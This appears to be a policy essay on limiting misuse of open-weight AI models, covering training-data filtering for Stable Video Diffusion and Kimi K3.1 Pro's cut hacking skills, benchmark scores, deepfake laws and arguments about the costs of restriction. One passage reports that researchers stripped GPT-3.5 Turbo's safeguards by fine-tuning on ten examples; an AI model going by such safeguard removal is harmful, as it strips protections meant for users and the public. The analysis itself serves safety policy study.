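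Few developers seem to try filtering. Documents for only four of the ten families mentioned it, and none reported testing whether further training would bring the ability back. The developer of Stable Video Diffusion relied on a license that discusses NCII at some length, but the technical report mentions no filtering. The model's share of results in the sexual Reddit forums was almost twice its share in the ordinary ones. This is what one would expect if users ignored the license, but one model is weak evidence, and sexual content isn't necessarily NCII.

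### Taking the hacking out of Kimi

Moonshot tried filtering on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model it announced in October 2026. During development, the company noticed that general training was also making the model better at hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company removed security-related material from two late stages of training but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code that the model chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

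Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills doubled its failure rate on a hacking test, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker who fails on one flaw can try another. The older Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% of the test, so ordinary progress added far more hacking ability than the cuts removed. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that an attacker could use instead, scored 85.7% on the same test.

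Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid an open release that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability," according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It said K3.1 Pro was still behind the best closed models, so the cuts to the model's hacking ability may have been enough to meet that aim. But anyone can still download a model that is very capable at hacking.

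The results for Stable Diffusion 2 and Kimi probably differ because of what the developers were trying to remove. An image model can draw landscapes well without having seen pornography. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as fixing one, so a developer can't remove all of that knowledge without making the model worse at programming. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of this trade-off. Filtering may work better for specialized knowledge that few customers need, such as how to make a particular weapon, and they cite early evidence for that.

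Governments can give developers a reason to do more to prevent misuse. A 2025 Arkansas law, which Kamachee and colleagues cite, lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the generator lacked reasonable safeguards. A week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware.

### What restriction costs

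Restrictions mostly burden people who follow the rules. Kamachee and colleagues, who want stricter moderation, also say that powerful open models support safety research and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Moonshot argues that open models let more organizations check their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Hugging Face's investigators needed an open model in July 2026 when commercial ones blocked their requests. The burden depends heavily on what a hub removes. The public loses almost nothing when a hub deletes a LoRA of a private woman's face, while deleting a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro would affect programmers, researchers and security teams around the world.

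Uneven enforcement is a further drawback. Rules that rely on what people write about a model, or about themselves on an access form, restrict honest people the most.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that limiting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people to places where nobody can see what they are doing. He says it also makes poorer countries more dependent on foreign companies. According to research he cites, only 30 countries have public cloud data centers with the processors that AI needs. Elsewhere, a hospital or ministry that wants to keep its data in the country may have to run a small open model on an ordinary server.

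Gomes adds that restricting open models doesn't address the real weakness, which is that further training can remove a model's safeguards. Researchers removed the safeguards from OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. So closed models are vulnerable too, but a company that hosts a model can at least inspect the training examples customers submit.

His evidence that restriction pushes people elsewhere comes mostly from outside model hubs. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organizations had banned. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but not how many comply. The survey would count a ban as broken even if it had stopped half of a company's employees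 from using the tool.

His point about visibility applies to hubs, however. Researchers could count models of real people much more easily before Civitai banned them than afterward, when many of the surviving copies were disguised. A hub that deletes models can reduce this loss of visibility by sharing their checksums with other hubs and researchers.

Gomes prefers supervised alternatives, such as monitored, subsidized cloud services and eventually chips whose compliance with agreed rules can be verified. This makes more sense for large models than for deepfake tools. A security team might accept monitored access to a powerful hacking model, but making fake nudes of a classmate has no legitimate use that supervised access could serve. New chips also wouldn't affect the graphics cards people already have at home, which are good enough to make these images.

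People who migrate after a removal may also become more skilled. Someone who would have downloaded a model from Civitai without speaking to anyone may end up on a forum where regulars share tools and advice, as they did on the 4chan deepfake thread. This could happen to a few casual users even if the removal makes most of them give up.
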